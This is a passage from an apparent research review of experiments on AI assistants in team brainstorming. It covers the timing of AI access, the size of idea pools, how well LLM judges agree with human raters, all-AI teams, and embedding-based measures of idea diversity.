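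1.64 − 0.66 ≈ 0.97 SD

The predicted gain is 0.974 standard deviations, calculated from the unrounded figures. Huang and colleagues estimate that the true quality of ideas has a standard deviation of 0.473 points, so the predicted gain is 0.974 × 0.473 = 0.46 points. The observed gain was 0.49 points. Returns fall quickly as the pool grows. Another 16 ideas, for a pool of 36, would add only about 0.13 points.

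In the same figures, an unaided team's best two ideas lie 0.31 points above the average idea. If a late team diluted them with two unexamined ideas, this lead would shrink to 0.16 points. Together with the screening premium, this dilution would put early teams 0.62 points ahead of late ones. The observed gap was 0.36 points, so the assistant's help with development may have made up some of the difference.

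This matters for spillover theory because, in the calculation, the assistant has no knowledge that the students lacked. With more time, the students might have thought of its backpack with a built-in dog lead themselves. Sixteen ideas from other students would have the same predicted effect, and pooling the notes of five unaided teams would yield about 20 ideas, minus any repeats. The assistant's ideas could still be called a spillover, since they derive from other people's texts and cost the team almost nothing. But the higher ratings would come from having more ideas, so they would not show that the team had learned anything about pets or backpacks.

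An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some teams the assistant and others the same number of ideas from unaided students. If both groups did equally well, the larger pool of ideas would be enough to explain the gain. If the teams with the assistant did better, its ideas would have to be better or more fully worked out.

### How much the larger pool really explains

The close match between 0.46 and 0.49 points is partly luck, since other reasonable assumptions give quite different predictions.

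| Change to the calculation | Predicted gain (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Quality has an SD of 0.54 points, because raters' strictness no longer counts as disagreement | 0.53 |
| Early teams keep three ideas, close to the 2.9 proposals they submitted | 0.38 |
| The pools include ideas that members noted but later removed (24 against 7) | 0.32 |
| Quality has an SD of 0.29 points, as it did among the proposals of a single team | 0.28 |
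| A team's judgement of its ideas correlates at only 0.5 with their quality | 0.23 |

The spread within a team matters because a team can choose only among its own ideas. The 0.29 figure is probably too low for this purpose, since it comes from proposals that had already passed a screen. The last row may be the most realistic, because Girotra and colleagues found that groups were poor at recognising their best ideas, and at P&G even unaided pairs picked their best idea only half the time.

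The ratings of individual proposals also raise doubts about how well the teams screened their ideas. If they chose well, proposals from the search stage should have scored higher than later ones, which were not screened. When an unaided team keeps the best two of four ideas, those two are expected to score, on average, 0.31 points higher than an average idea. Huang and colleagues compared proposals within the same schedule and found a lead of only 0.02 points, with a 95 percent interval from about –0.15 to 0.20. This is not a clean test, because teams decided which ideas to keep and later proposals may have had more help from the assistant.

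Something besides the number of ideas therefore probably contributed. The assistant's ideas may have been better than the students', or written out so fully that teams had more time to improve them. In the model, early and unaided teams develop their ideas by the same amount, so it cannot explain why early teams gained most in elaboration. The larger pool of ideas is still a plausible cause of much of the gain, but the experiment does not show that it was the only cause.

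### What the logs show about knowledge

| | Early | Continuous | Late | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas in notes after the search stage | 19.8 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Of these, members' own | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Final text that matches search-stage material | 71% | 32% | 5% | 22% |
| Proposals submitted | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Early access multiplied the pool of ideas by five, but members' own ideas fell from 3.9 to 1.3. The assistant seems to have replaced much of the students' own brainstorming. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers counted. They classed an idea as the assistant's if it resembled one of its answers, but the assistant received the team's latest 100 chat messages with every query. If a student suggested a treat dispenser in the chat and the assistant reworded it, the idea would count as the assistant's. The notes also leave out ideas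 that members mentioned only in the chat, which may be why they show only about four ideas from three people in 15 minutes.

In the model, losing these ideas makes almost no difference. Adding them back would enlarge the early pool from about 20 ideas to 22 and add 0.02 points. But this assumes that ideas are interchangeable, and a nurse's idea may rest on experience that no language model has. A company's specialists could lose more than students designing a map for their shoes, who had little private knowledge to lose.

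A team might avoid this loss by writing down its own ideas before turning to the assistant, but none of the five schedules required it. There is some evidence from people working alone. In *Timing Matters* (2025), Huang and colleagues compared writers who used an LLM before thinking of their own ideas with writers who used it afterwards. They report that those who used it first moved closer to its suggestions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*, describes an experiment with 403 employees of the clothing company H&M. Those who started alone and then used AI felt more ownership of the result than those who had AI throughout. The article gives no ratings of the ideas, so it doesn't show whether starting alone affected their quality.

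Late teams largely started over. Only 11 percent of the ideas in their notes reappeared in the submission, compared with 32 percent for unaided teams. They also used 29 percent of their selection-stage queries to ask for new ideas, compared with 11 percent for teams with continuous access, although the assistant had the same instructions. Earlier access was assigned at random, so it must have caused the difference. Some of the difference came from late teams learning to use the assistant, but without each team's first three queries, the shares were still 21 and 9 percent.

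The match with search-stage text is harder to compare between early and unaided teams because the assistant writes its ideas in full sentences, which a team can copy. A student's note of a few words has to be expanded into a longer description, so most of the sentences are new even if the idea is the same.

#### Answers that only one member saw

To trace the assistant's ideas, Huang and colleagues split its answers into 8,603 pieces and looked for similar sentences in the chat and the final submission. Of the late teams' pieces, 9.6 percent entered the submission without appearing in the chat, compared with 3.9 percent of the early teams'. Among only the pieces that reached a submission, about 41 percent of the late teams' had never appeared in the chat, compared with 27 percent of the early teams'.

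Some of the assistant's material never came up in discussion, like the unshared facts in Stasser and Titus's experiment. It still reached the final document, and the other two members had no chance to correct it or build on it. Late teams also asked for finished text more often, which explains part of the difference. When Huang and colleagues compared requests of the same type, the gap between late and early output shrank from 5.1 to 3.3 percentage points (p = 0.046).

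Bypassing the chat did not necessarily make proposals worse. Teams with continuous access used 11.3 percent of their output this way in the selection stage and 29.3 percent in the final review, yet their ratings matched those of early teams. Much of that late output may have been polished wording for ideas the team had already discussed.

The experiment cannot show whether knowledge spillover between teammates rose or fell, because nobody counted the facts that members contributed from their own knowledge. Early teams posted about 1,600 characters in the search-stage chat, compared with 600 for unaided teams, but sent about 16 fewer messages over the whole session (p = 0.11). Pasting in the assistant's answers would make messages longer but not more frequent, and 28 percent of the assistant's output did appear in the chat.

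The assistant also did not clearly make different teams' submissions more alike. Submissions from teams that got the assistant early resembled one another slightly more than those from unaided teams, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). This measure compares wording, so it could miss two teams that describe the same product in different words.

### When more proposals count as better work

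Late teams submitted 73 percent more proposals than unaided teams, but the average rating of their proposals was not detectably higher. Whether late access helped therefore depends on what an organisation wants from the session.

Late teams submitted 1.53 more proposals than unaided teams, so a bonus of 0.1 points per proposal would increase their lead from 0.13 to 0.13 + (0.1 × 1.53) = 0.28 points, which is significant (p = 0.043). Early teams would still be ahead of late teams, which trailed them by 0.36 points without the bonus. Late teams submitted 0.78 more proposals than early teams, so they would catch up at a bonus of 0.46 points per proposal.

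A company that wants one excellent idea can also compare teams by their best proposals. On this measure, late access did help. Teams that got the assistant late scored 0.43 points higher than unaided teams (p = 0.001), and teams that got it early scored 0.65 points higher. However, the researchers used each rater's favourite proposal from each team. A rater with more proposals to choose from is more likely to give one of them a high score by luck, so the gain in true quality is probably smaller.

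### A warning against relying on the assistant

After every answer, one group of teams with early access saw a warning that AI output was only a starting point, might be inaccurate or incomplete, and was worth discussing with teammates. These teams asked somewhat fewer questions, and the share of their final sentences that closely matched the assistant's output fell from 65 to 47 percent (p = 0.020).

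Their ratings were 0.17 points lower than those of early teams without the warning, but the difference was not significant. Huang and colleagues conclude that the warning reduced reliance without changing quality. The result shows that a short warning can change how much people copy, but the effect on quality is uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from –0.49 to 0.15 points, so the warning could have lowered ratings by as much as early access raised them.

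### The screen, the clock and the prompt

The early and late assistants differed in their hidden instructions as well as their timing. The early assistant, used during the search stage, was instructed to provide as many ideas as possible. The one used later, during selection, was instructed to refine products, assess their market potential and help choose the best. Huang and colleagues argue that this difference is part of late access in practice, since a company would configure the tool for the task at hand. But the 0.36-point gap is therefore the combined effect of the timing and the instructions.

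Comparing late and continuous teams avoids this problem within the selection stage, where both had the same assistant with the same instructions. The comparison shows that earlier access changes how teams use the tool later, but not how late teams would have done with an assistant told to generate ideas.

The screen also always fell at minute 15, so late teams, unlike early ones, had already passed it and also had less time left. Perhaps any team that gets an assistant with only 25 minutes left does worse, whether or not it has already chosen its ideas. Huang and colleagues suggest moving the screen and the access window separately, so that some teams get the assistant late in the session but before they choose. Removing the reward for quantity would test whether late teams still add ideas without examining them.

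The safest choice for a company seems to be making the assistant available while the team is still collecting ideas. Leaving it on afterwards did no detectable harm. The evidence comes from students who spent 40 minutes on invented tasks and communicated only by typing, so a project with several rounds of selection may work differently.

### Ten LLM judges that missed the difference

Huang and colleagues also had ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the proposals on the same criteria. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the unaided teams.

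| Schedule | Human raters (SD) | LLM judges (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Late | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Continuous | 0.77 | 1.41 |

The models gave higher quality ratings to teams with access to AI, but they rated teams that got it late at least as highly as teams that got it early. A company that relied on these ratings would conclude that timing makes no difference.

The human and model ratings disagreed over timing partly because the models marked down long lists less. Each extra proposal in a submission was associated with a drop of 0.18 points in the human ratings but only 0.06 in the models'. This difference explains about a sixth of the disagreement. Adding the share of AI-written sentences and the quality of the text raises that to about a third. The rest comes from the two panels rating the same proposals differently.

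The models' ratings agreed with each other far more than the human ratings did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 against 0.44. This is partly because there were ten models, and models with similar training can also share the same mistakes. Nobody built the products, so the experiment does not prove that the human ratings of the late proposals were right either.

Other studies find anything from weak to fairly good agreement between LLM judges and people. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.159. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, concludes that LLM judges are at most a coarse filter. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six models and three trained people rated 1,103 ideas, and the models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.50.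 Of 26 standards people use to judge creativity, the models as a group treated only 17 as important. They gave little weight to a product's brand, fashionability or mass-market appeal.

LLM judges may also favour text from other models. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a gap that the scientists' ratings did not support. Such a bias would be especially harmful when comparing assisted and unaided teams.

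Newer models do better on some tests. *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with three human experts on 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, slightly above the 0.57 among the experts themselves. But AI systems had produced all 72 ideas, so the test could not show whether the model favours AI text over human text.

A judge whose scores correlate highly with those of experts can still miss an effect like that of timing. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the two panels' team scores correlated at 0.61. If two equally large groups differ by 0.62 SD, that difference accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in their scores. A judge could agree perfectly with the experts on the differences within each group, detect no difference between the groups and still correlate with the experts at more than 0.95. A company would therefore need to check that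 an LLM judge finds the same differences between groups as human experts do before using it to compare ways of working.

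## Other team experiments: null results, shared assistants and all-AI teams

Experiments have tested teams that share one AI assistant, teams in which each member has one, and AI as a replacement for a colleague or the whole team. The results are mixed. In two small experiments, AI made no detectable difference to quality. In a larger one, teams with an assistant did better than teams without one, but giving every member an assistant brought no further improvement. People working with an AI agent made advertisements that performed about as well as those made by human pairs, and teams of only AI agents clearly outscored human teams. None of the researchers counted the facts that members told one another, so the evidence on knowledge spillovers between members is indirect.

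*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) sorts earlier studies of AI brainstorming tools by the stage of the session and by whether the AI is a peer that contributes ideas, a facilitator that organises them or an expert that supplies specialist information. Most of the tools were peers that helped teams generate ideas. Few were facilitators, although a facilitator might do more to bring out what members already know. The experiments below also mostly test AI as a source of ideas.

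### Fewer human ideas in a shared chat

Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, recruited 24 people at a Japanese university to brainstorm in 15-minute text chats on questions such as how a café could increase its sales. In groups with AI, anyone could ask an agent built on GPT-4o mini for three ideas, and the whole group saw its answer. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, some of the AI's suggestions bypassed the chat.

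Two raters who did not know the conditions scored the ideas people wrote from 1 to 7. The table gives the number of human ideas per three people. For the last two rounds, this number is three times the average per person.

| Round | Condition | Human ideas | Originality | Elaboration | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups without AI | 17.4 | 3.31 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| 2 | Groups with AI | 8.1 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.78 |
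| 3 | Groups with AI | 12.9 | 3.94 | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| 4 | Individuals with AI | 19.8 | 3.19 | 3.41 | 3.58 |

Between the first and second rounds, the number of human ideas fell by more than half (p = 0.02), while their quality did not change significantly. The total number of ideas did not fall, because the AI wrote about 60 percent of the second-round ideas, bringing the total to roughly 20 per group. The raters did not score the AI's ideas, so the experiment does not show whether the ideas as a whole got better or worse.

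Members may have held back because the AI could do the work. They rated their own effort at 5.03 out of 7 with AI and 5.67 without it, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with 75 people who brainstormed individually. Those who used a model did better than those who didn't when the model's ideas were counted, but their own ideas were no better. The paper discusses "smart loafing", or putting in less effort to save mental resources when a machine can take over.

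This may be sensible for someone working alone, but a team member who offers fewer ideas gives colleagues fewer chances to learn what that member knows. The drop in human ideas therefore fits the prediction that teammates exchange less when they have an assistant, but nobody checked how much private knowledge the missing ideas would have contained.

The experiment had only eight groups per condition, so it could rule out very little. If the groups count as independent, the 95 percent interval for AI's effect on the originality of human ideas runs from a loss of about 1.3 SD to a gain of about 0.9 SD. That excludes a gain as large as the one in Regensburg, but not a gain of 0.8 SD. An experiment of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.5 SD. The fall in the number of human ideas is better established, but its size is also uncertain, ranging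 from about 2 to 17 ideas per group.

The order of the rounds is another problem, because everyone worked without AI first and only the topics alternated. Groups with AI had about five more human ideas in the third round than in the second, and their originality rating was 0.76 points higher. The condition was the same in both rounds, so the differences must have come from the new topics, more practice or chance.

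Groups scored significantly higher than individuals with AI on originality, elaboration and flexibility, which suggests that human colleagues still add something. But the gap in originality was 0.75 points, no larger than the change between two rounds in the same condition. The individual sessions also came last in an experiment that took about two hours, so people may have scored lower because they were tired.

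### A small test with general and specialised tasks

Govers and colleagues also ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce those risks. Some teams had a tool built on GPT-4.1 that could suggest ideas, group them and find reports of real incidents. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly.

Teams discussing a chatbot companion produced 242 items with AI and 163 without it. Raters found the assisted teams' items more plausible and more engaging, but mostly no more novel. Teams discussing a system that allocates donor kidneys also listed more items with AI, but most quality ratings did not differ. This loosely fits the prediction that an assistant helps little when a task depends on private or tacit knowledge, though much knowledge about kidney allocation is public.

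The evidence is very thin, however. The chatbot comparison had three teams with AI and three without, and the kidney comparison had two of each. Govers and colleagues report many highly significant differences, but they do not describe adjusting for items that came from the same team. One unusually good team could have produced much of the gain.

Participants' comments are more useful for designing a tool. Many wanted to think of their own ideas first and bring in AI when they got stuck. They liked its help with grouping ideas, but one said the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

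### One assistant or one for each member

In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) tested a larger sample of 435 professionals and students in 122 teams of three to five. Each team wrote a series of articles about careers for college students and a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account with GPT-4, and some had an account for each member. Six online judges rated each piece of work from 1 to 10 without knowing the team's condition.

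| Condition | Overall quality |
|---|---|
| Team without AI | 5.59 |
| Team with one shared assistant | 5.99 |
| Team with one assistant per member | 5.97 |
| One person with an assistant (separate experiment) | 5.22 |

Li and colleagues write that AI explained only 2 to 4 percent of the variance in performance, which makes the effect sound tiny. This figure is the share of the differences between scores that having AI accounts for, and it is not a gain in percentage points. If a share p of the teams has AI and the gap between the groups is d standard deviations, AI explains p(1 − p)d² of the variance. About two-thirds of the teams had AI, and it explained 3.7 percent of the variance in overall quality, so

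d = √(0.037 / (2/3 × 1/3)) ≈ 0.41 SD

That is slightly more than the assistant's effect on individuals at Procter & Gamble and nearly three times its effect on pairs there. By the same calculation, novelty rose by about 0.34 SD and usefulness by 0.25 SD, but the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant at the usual level.

As in Regensburg, each team contributed two results, and Li and colleagues do not mention adjusting for this. If a team's two scores correlate at 0.5, the gain in overall quality would still be significant, but the gain in novelty might not be.

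Giving each member an assistant, rather than one for the team to share, changed overall quality by only –0.02 points. In a second analysis, the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from –0.30 to 0.17 points, so any benefit of extra assistants was probably less than half the benefit of having one at all. Li and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 1,355 in favour of no difference. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it depends on which effects the analyst considered plausible beforehand. A factor this large would arise if Li and colleagues had allowed for effects of more than a hundred points on a ten-point scale, so the interval is a better guide to the size of any difference.

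Teams with one assistant per member had more extreme results, both good and bad, which could suit a company that keeps only the best proposal from many sessions. Larger teams seemed to make better use of the extra assistants, as did teams whose members knew each other well or had higher IQs, but most of these differences were only marginally significant.

#### Concentrated use and conversation between members

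When every member had an assistant, teams scored higher if a few people wrote most of the prompt text. Li and colleagues measured how unevenly members shared the writing with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person writes everything. The result did not hold for the number of exchanges with the assistant.

They suggest that teams may benefit from having AI specialists. But members decided how much to use the assistant, so the teams with concentrated use may have done well because they happened to include a talented writer who prompted a lot. To test the recommendation, researchers would have to assign the specialist role at random.

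If one person handles the assistant, the others may also have more time to talk. Li and colleagues asked members about "information elaboration", broadly, how well a team exchanges and uses its members' information. Answers from teams with and without AI did not differ significantly, so they give no sign that the assistant reduced knowledge spillover between members. This evidence is weak because members cannot report facts that their colleagues never mentioned.

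#### People working alone with AI

The 139 people who worked alone with an assistant scored lower than even the unaided teams. At Procter & Gamble, by contrast, individuals with AI did at least as well as unaided pairs. Li's teams were larger, so they had more people to share the work and more knowledge to draw on.

Differences in judging and working time complicate this comparison. Li and colleagues recruited the individuals for a second experiment and used a similar but possibly different panel of judges, so stricter judging could explain part of the gap. The individuals also finished much faster. After adjustment for time, they scored only 0.15 points below the unaided teams, a difference that was not significant, but they still trailed the teams with AI. The adjustment does not prove that more time would have helped, because those who chose to work longer may have been more motivated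 or more careful.

### AI in place of a colleague

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) used AI to replace one of two partners rather than adding it to a team. They had 2,234 Americans make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another participant or an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants were not told whether their partner was human until afterwards, but 94.5 percent of those who worked with AI and answered the question guessed correctly.

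The figures in the table are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages that Ju and Aral report.

| | Person with AI | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Advertisements per pair | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Messages sent per person | 35 | 22 |
| Share of messages that were social or emotional | 47% | 57% |
| Social or emotional messages per person | 16 | 13 |

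People working with an AI agent each made about 50 percent more advertisements than people in human pairs. A human pair still made about 30 percent more in total than one person with an agent, but used twice the human labour.

More than a thousand members of the public rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. They rated the text of ads made with AI 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower, and were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. The texts made with AI were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Ads made with AI had a click rate about 1 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from roughly –6 to 4 percent. This null result is far more informative than Kamada's because it rules out all but small differences in clicks.

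Human pairs devoted a 23 percent larger share of their messages to social and emotional matters than people working with AI did. But people working with AI sent so many more messages overall that they probably sent more social ones too. More social conversation was correlated with higher output among human pairs and lower output among people working with AI, though a friendly tone may be a result of work going well.

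The message categories do not measure how much the partners learned from each other. A message about the task could contain a useful fact from someone's job or just a request for a shorter headline. The participants were strangers recruited online, and the task required no specialist knowledge, so they probably had little to teach each other. An engineer and a marketer developing a product could lose much more if AI replaced one of them.

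AI also seems to have replaced a teammate in *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 70 research proposals by 35 student teams, about half of which had AI. It matched only 19 of the surveyed students to the AI condition and 31 to the human one, which suggests that many of the AI teams had just one human member. Human reviewers rated proposals made with AI 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, or about 0.08 SD. With each team counted once, the 95 percent interval runs from about –0.6 to 0.7 SD, so AI could have helped or harmed quality considerably.

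The conditions also shared a research question in only one of 20 cases, so harder questions in one condition could have hidden an effect. Revising the proposals a week later improved them whether or not the team had AI. As a judge, GPT-4.1 favoured the proposals made with AI, but the human reviewers did not.

### Teams made up entirely of AI agents

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of LLM agents. The human teams had three or six members, recruited mainly through universities, and they had up to 12 minutes to agree on each idea. The six tasks included reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving and stopping an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry".

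Five trained human judges rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. Before the judging, GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style, at about 100 words each. Longer and smoother writing is therefore much less likely to explain the ratings here than in the Regensburg and Procter & Gamble experiments. The rewriting could have introduced a different bias if it left out what was unusual about some human ideas.

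Hu and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score.

| | AI teams | Human teams | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 | 1.29 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 | 0.08 |
| Creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 | 1.50 |

The AI teams' ideas were much more novel than the human teams' and about equally useful. The best AI idea scored 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the best human idea, but the AI teams had 13 times as many attempts. A fairer comparison is the 95th-percentile score, which was 0.47 for AI teams and 0.31 for human teams.

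Most of this advantage did not depend on teamwork. Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, which was 70 to 80 percent of the best AI teams' lead over human teams. The remaining 20 to 30 percent may overstate the benefit of teamwork, because Hu and colleagues compared each model working alone with its most successful team setup. Teams of six did no better than teams of three, whether their members were people or agents.

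Discussion helped some AI teams. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.212 without discussion and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with earlier ones. Every agent in these teams ran on the same model, so they all had the same knowledge from training. They could still share new combinations of ideas and expose weak ones through discussion. Human teams might also improve their ideas this way, so better ideas after a discussion do not prove that members learned facts from each other.

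The human teams had little opportunity to use specialist knowledge, because problems such as finding a cure for the "sorry" disease don't require a company's internal records or years of nursing experience. On general problems like these, a company might get more creative ideas from AI agents than from an unaided team. But Hu and colleagues did not test teams that combined people and AI, so they cannot say whether people would have improved the agents' ideas or chosen better among them.

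The study tested personas, which the Regensburg software also used. GPT-4.1 teams whose agents each had a different persona scored 0.267 for creativity, compared with 0.269 for teams without personas. The personas made ideas more useful but less novel. They were based on descriptions of real participants rather than invented to suit each problem, so the comparison with Regensburg is not exact. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that personas caused the large gain in Regensburg.

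## The Wharton product-idea studies: better ideas, but more alike

Terwiesch and colleagues compared product ideas from business students and LLMs. Nobody worked in a team, and the judges were potential customers rather than experts, so the studies cannot show whether an assistant helps a team. But the researchers, most of them at the Wharton School, separately examined how good an idea is, how well it is written, how novel it is and how much it differs from the others, which the team experiments mostly mixed together. Customers preferred GPT-4's ideas to the students', and better writing does not seem to be the main reason. GPT-4's ideas were somewhat less novel and much more alike, though, which fits the prediction that teams drawing on one source will have more similar ideas.

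### Four hundred products for students

The human ideas came from a product design course in 2021, before LLMs were in wide use. Fifty MBA students thought up physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less, and 200 of their ideas were picked at random. In May 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same task and collected another 200 ideas. For half of these, the prompt included six student ideas that had done well in earlier classes.

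College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, on a five-point scale from 0 percent ("definitely would not purchase") to 100 percent. About 20 people rated each idea. Another panel rated novelty in the same way. The last row of the table shows how similar the ideas in each group were in content, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with six examples |
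|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas in the top tenth and the students produced five, so GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to rank there. On average, its ideas scored six to nine points higher in purchase intent. The gap between the students' weak and strong ideas suggests a standard deviation (SD) of about 11.5 points, which makes the average gain 0.5 to 0.8 SD. A gain of that size can have a large effect on the top tenth, because when a whole bell curve moves up, the proportions change most at the ends. A shift of 0.65 SD with no change of shape would give GPT-4 about 31 of the best 40 ideas and the students nine, a ratio of just over three. The observed ratio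 is much less certain than the average gain because it depends on only five student ideas, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 3 to 17.

The percentages are also not sales forecasts. The order stays the same under a second set of weights that discounts stated interest more heavily, with the students' ideas averaging 7.6 percent and GPT-4's about 9.4 and 10.5 percent.

The six examples come close to a direct test of added knowledge because they gave the model other people's successful ideas. The examples raised purchase intent by about 3 points, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

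### Wording against substance

Fluent text could have raised the ratings at Regensburg and Procter & Gamble. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style without adding details. A new panel rated the originals and the rewrites, and nobody saw both versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from –0.5 to 2.3. GPT-4's own ideas had led by at least 5.9 points, so style could explain at most about 40 percent of that lead, and probably much less.

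The test covers style but not completeness. GPT-4's ideas may have been rated higher partly because they named materials and uses that the students had left out, and a rewrite that adds no detail would not reproduce that effect. The researchers also point out that MBA students have a lot of training in pitching, so other people might gain more from a rewrite. The texts were also short and similar in length, at about 70 words from GPT-4 and 63 from the students. Length could have mattered much more at Procter & Gamble, where AI more than doubled it.

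The second panel also rated the original student ideas at 55.6 percent, compared with 40.4 from the first panel. That difference is larger than any gain from AI, even though the ideas were the same. The students' ideas may have looked worse to the first panel next to GPT-4's, or the second panel may have been more generous. Either way, purchase-intent scores are useful mainly for comparing ideas rated by the same panel.

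### Disagreement over novelty

Terwiesch and colleagues call the loss of novelty small. It comes to about a third of an SD, which is less than the gain in purchase intent but not trivial. They also divided the 400 ideas at the middle score for purchase intent and for novelty:

| | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted and novel | 48 | 48 |
| Wanted but familiar | 30 | 74 |
| Novel but less wanted | 69 | 34 |
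| Neither | 53 | 44 |

GPT-4's lead came entirely from products that customers wanted but found familiar. The students produced as many ideas that were both new and desirable as GPT-4 did.

Two comparisons from 2024, using the models of that time, had reached opposite conclusions about whether people or AI had more novel ideas. In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) held a contest for business ideas that reuse materials. The 300 evaluators each judged 13 of 234 solutions, of which 54 came from people and 180 from GPT-4 with human guidance. They rated the human solutions as more novel, both on average and among the most novel solutions, but rated the GPT-4 solutions higher for financial value, environmental value and overall quality. In *Comparing the Ideation Quality of Humans With Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Joosten, Bilgram and colleagues (2024) found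 that ChatGPT's ideas were more novel than those of human professionals, more useful to customers and about equally feasible.

The two studies had different human competitors. An open contest attracts people from many industries, while professional product developers may think alike. The studies also used different judges. According to Terwiesch and colleagues, a single expert gave the novelty scores in the study by Joosten and colleagues. The 3,900 evaluations that Boussioux and colleagues collected are better evidence, and the Wharton results agree with them.

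These results may not hold for every task. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a statistical summary of 17 experiments from 2022 to early 2025, found a small overall advantage for AI that was not statistically significant. AI's apparent advantage in originality depended on a few studies with very large effects.

### How to measure idea diversity

To measure how much the ideas in a set differ, researchers use software that turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The Wharton studies used 512 numbers per idea. One can think of each list as an arrow, and ideas with related meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of ideas a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

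similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of all its pairs.

Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate this with a book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The first two are adjustable stands that make reading more comfortable, while the strap solves a different problem. Suppose the similarity is 0.70 between the book holder and the riser, 0.15 between the book holder and the strap, and 0.20 between the riser and the strap. The average similarity is 0.35, so the diversity is 0.65. If the strap is replaced by a tablet stand that has similarities of 0.75 and 0.70 with the other two products, the average rises to 0.72 and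 diversity falls to 0.28.

Suppose customers give the three products in each set purchase intents of 30, 45 and 60 percent. Both sets then have the same spread of quality, although one consists of three stands. An unchanged spread of quality scores therefore does not show that diversity is unchanged. In the Wharton data, the standard deviation of purchase intent was about the same for students and GPT-4, but average similarity was nearly twice as high for GPT-4's ideas. Likewise, the unchanged gap between the best and worst ideas at Procter & Gamble does not show that the ideas remained as diverse.

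#### Similar ideas or similar sentences

Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit, but whose sentences had a similarity of only 0.37. An LLM's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

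To check whether writing style explained the similarity, Terwiesch and colleagues had another model rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style. Between 80 and 90 percent of the difference in similarity remained. Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products by the kind of fitness, the psychological need and the form of the product, instead of using embeddings. When 99 people gave ten ideas each, they covered 208 combinations of these categories, while 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o covered 89. The loss of diversity was therefore real, but embeddings made the standardised gap look two to three times as large.

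The Wharton researchers also reanalysed data from three earlier studies, including the contest by Boussioux and colleagues. AI ideas were more alike in every comparison, by between 0.38 and 5.5 SD. The SD here measures how much ideas vary in their average similarity to the rest of their set. This variation is usually very small, so even a modest change can amount to several SD, and the figures are not comparable with SD effects on quality. Each idea also counts towards every other idea's average, so the scores are not independent and the p-values are probably too small.

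### Ten teams with five ideas

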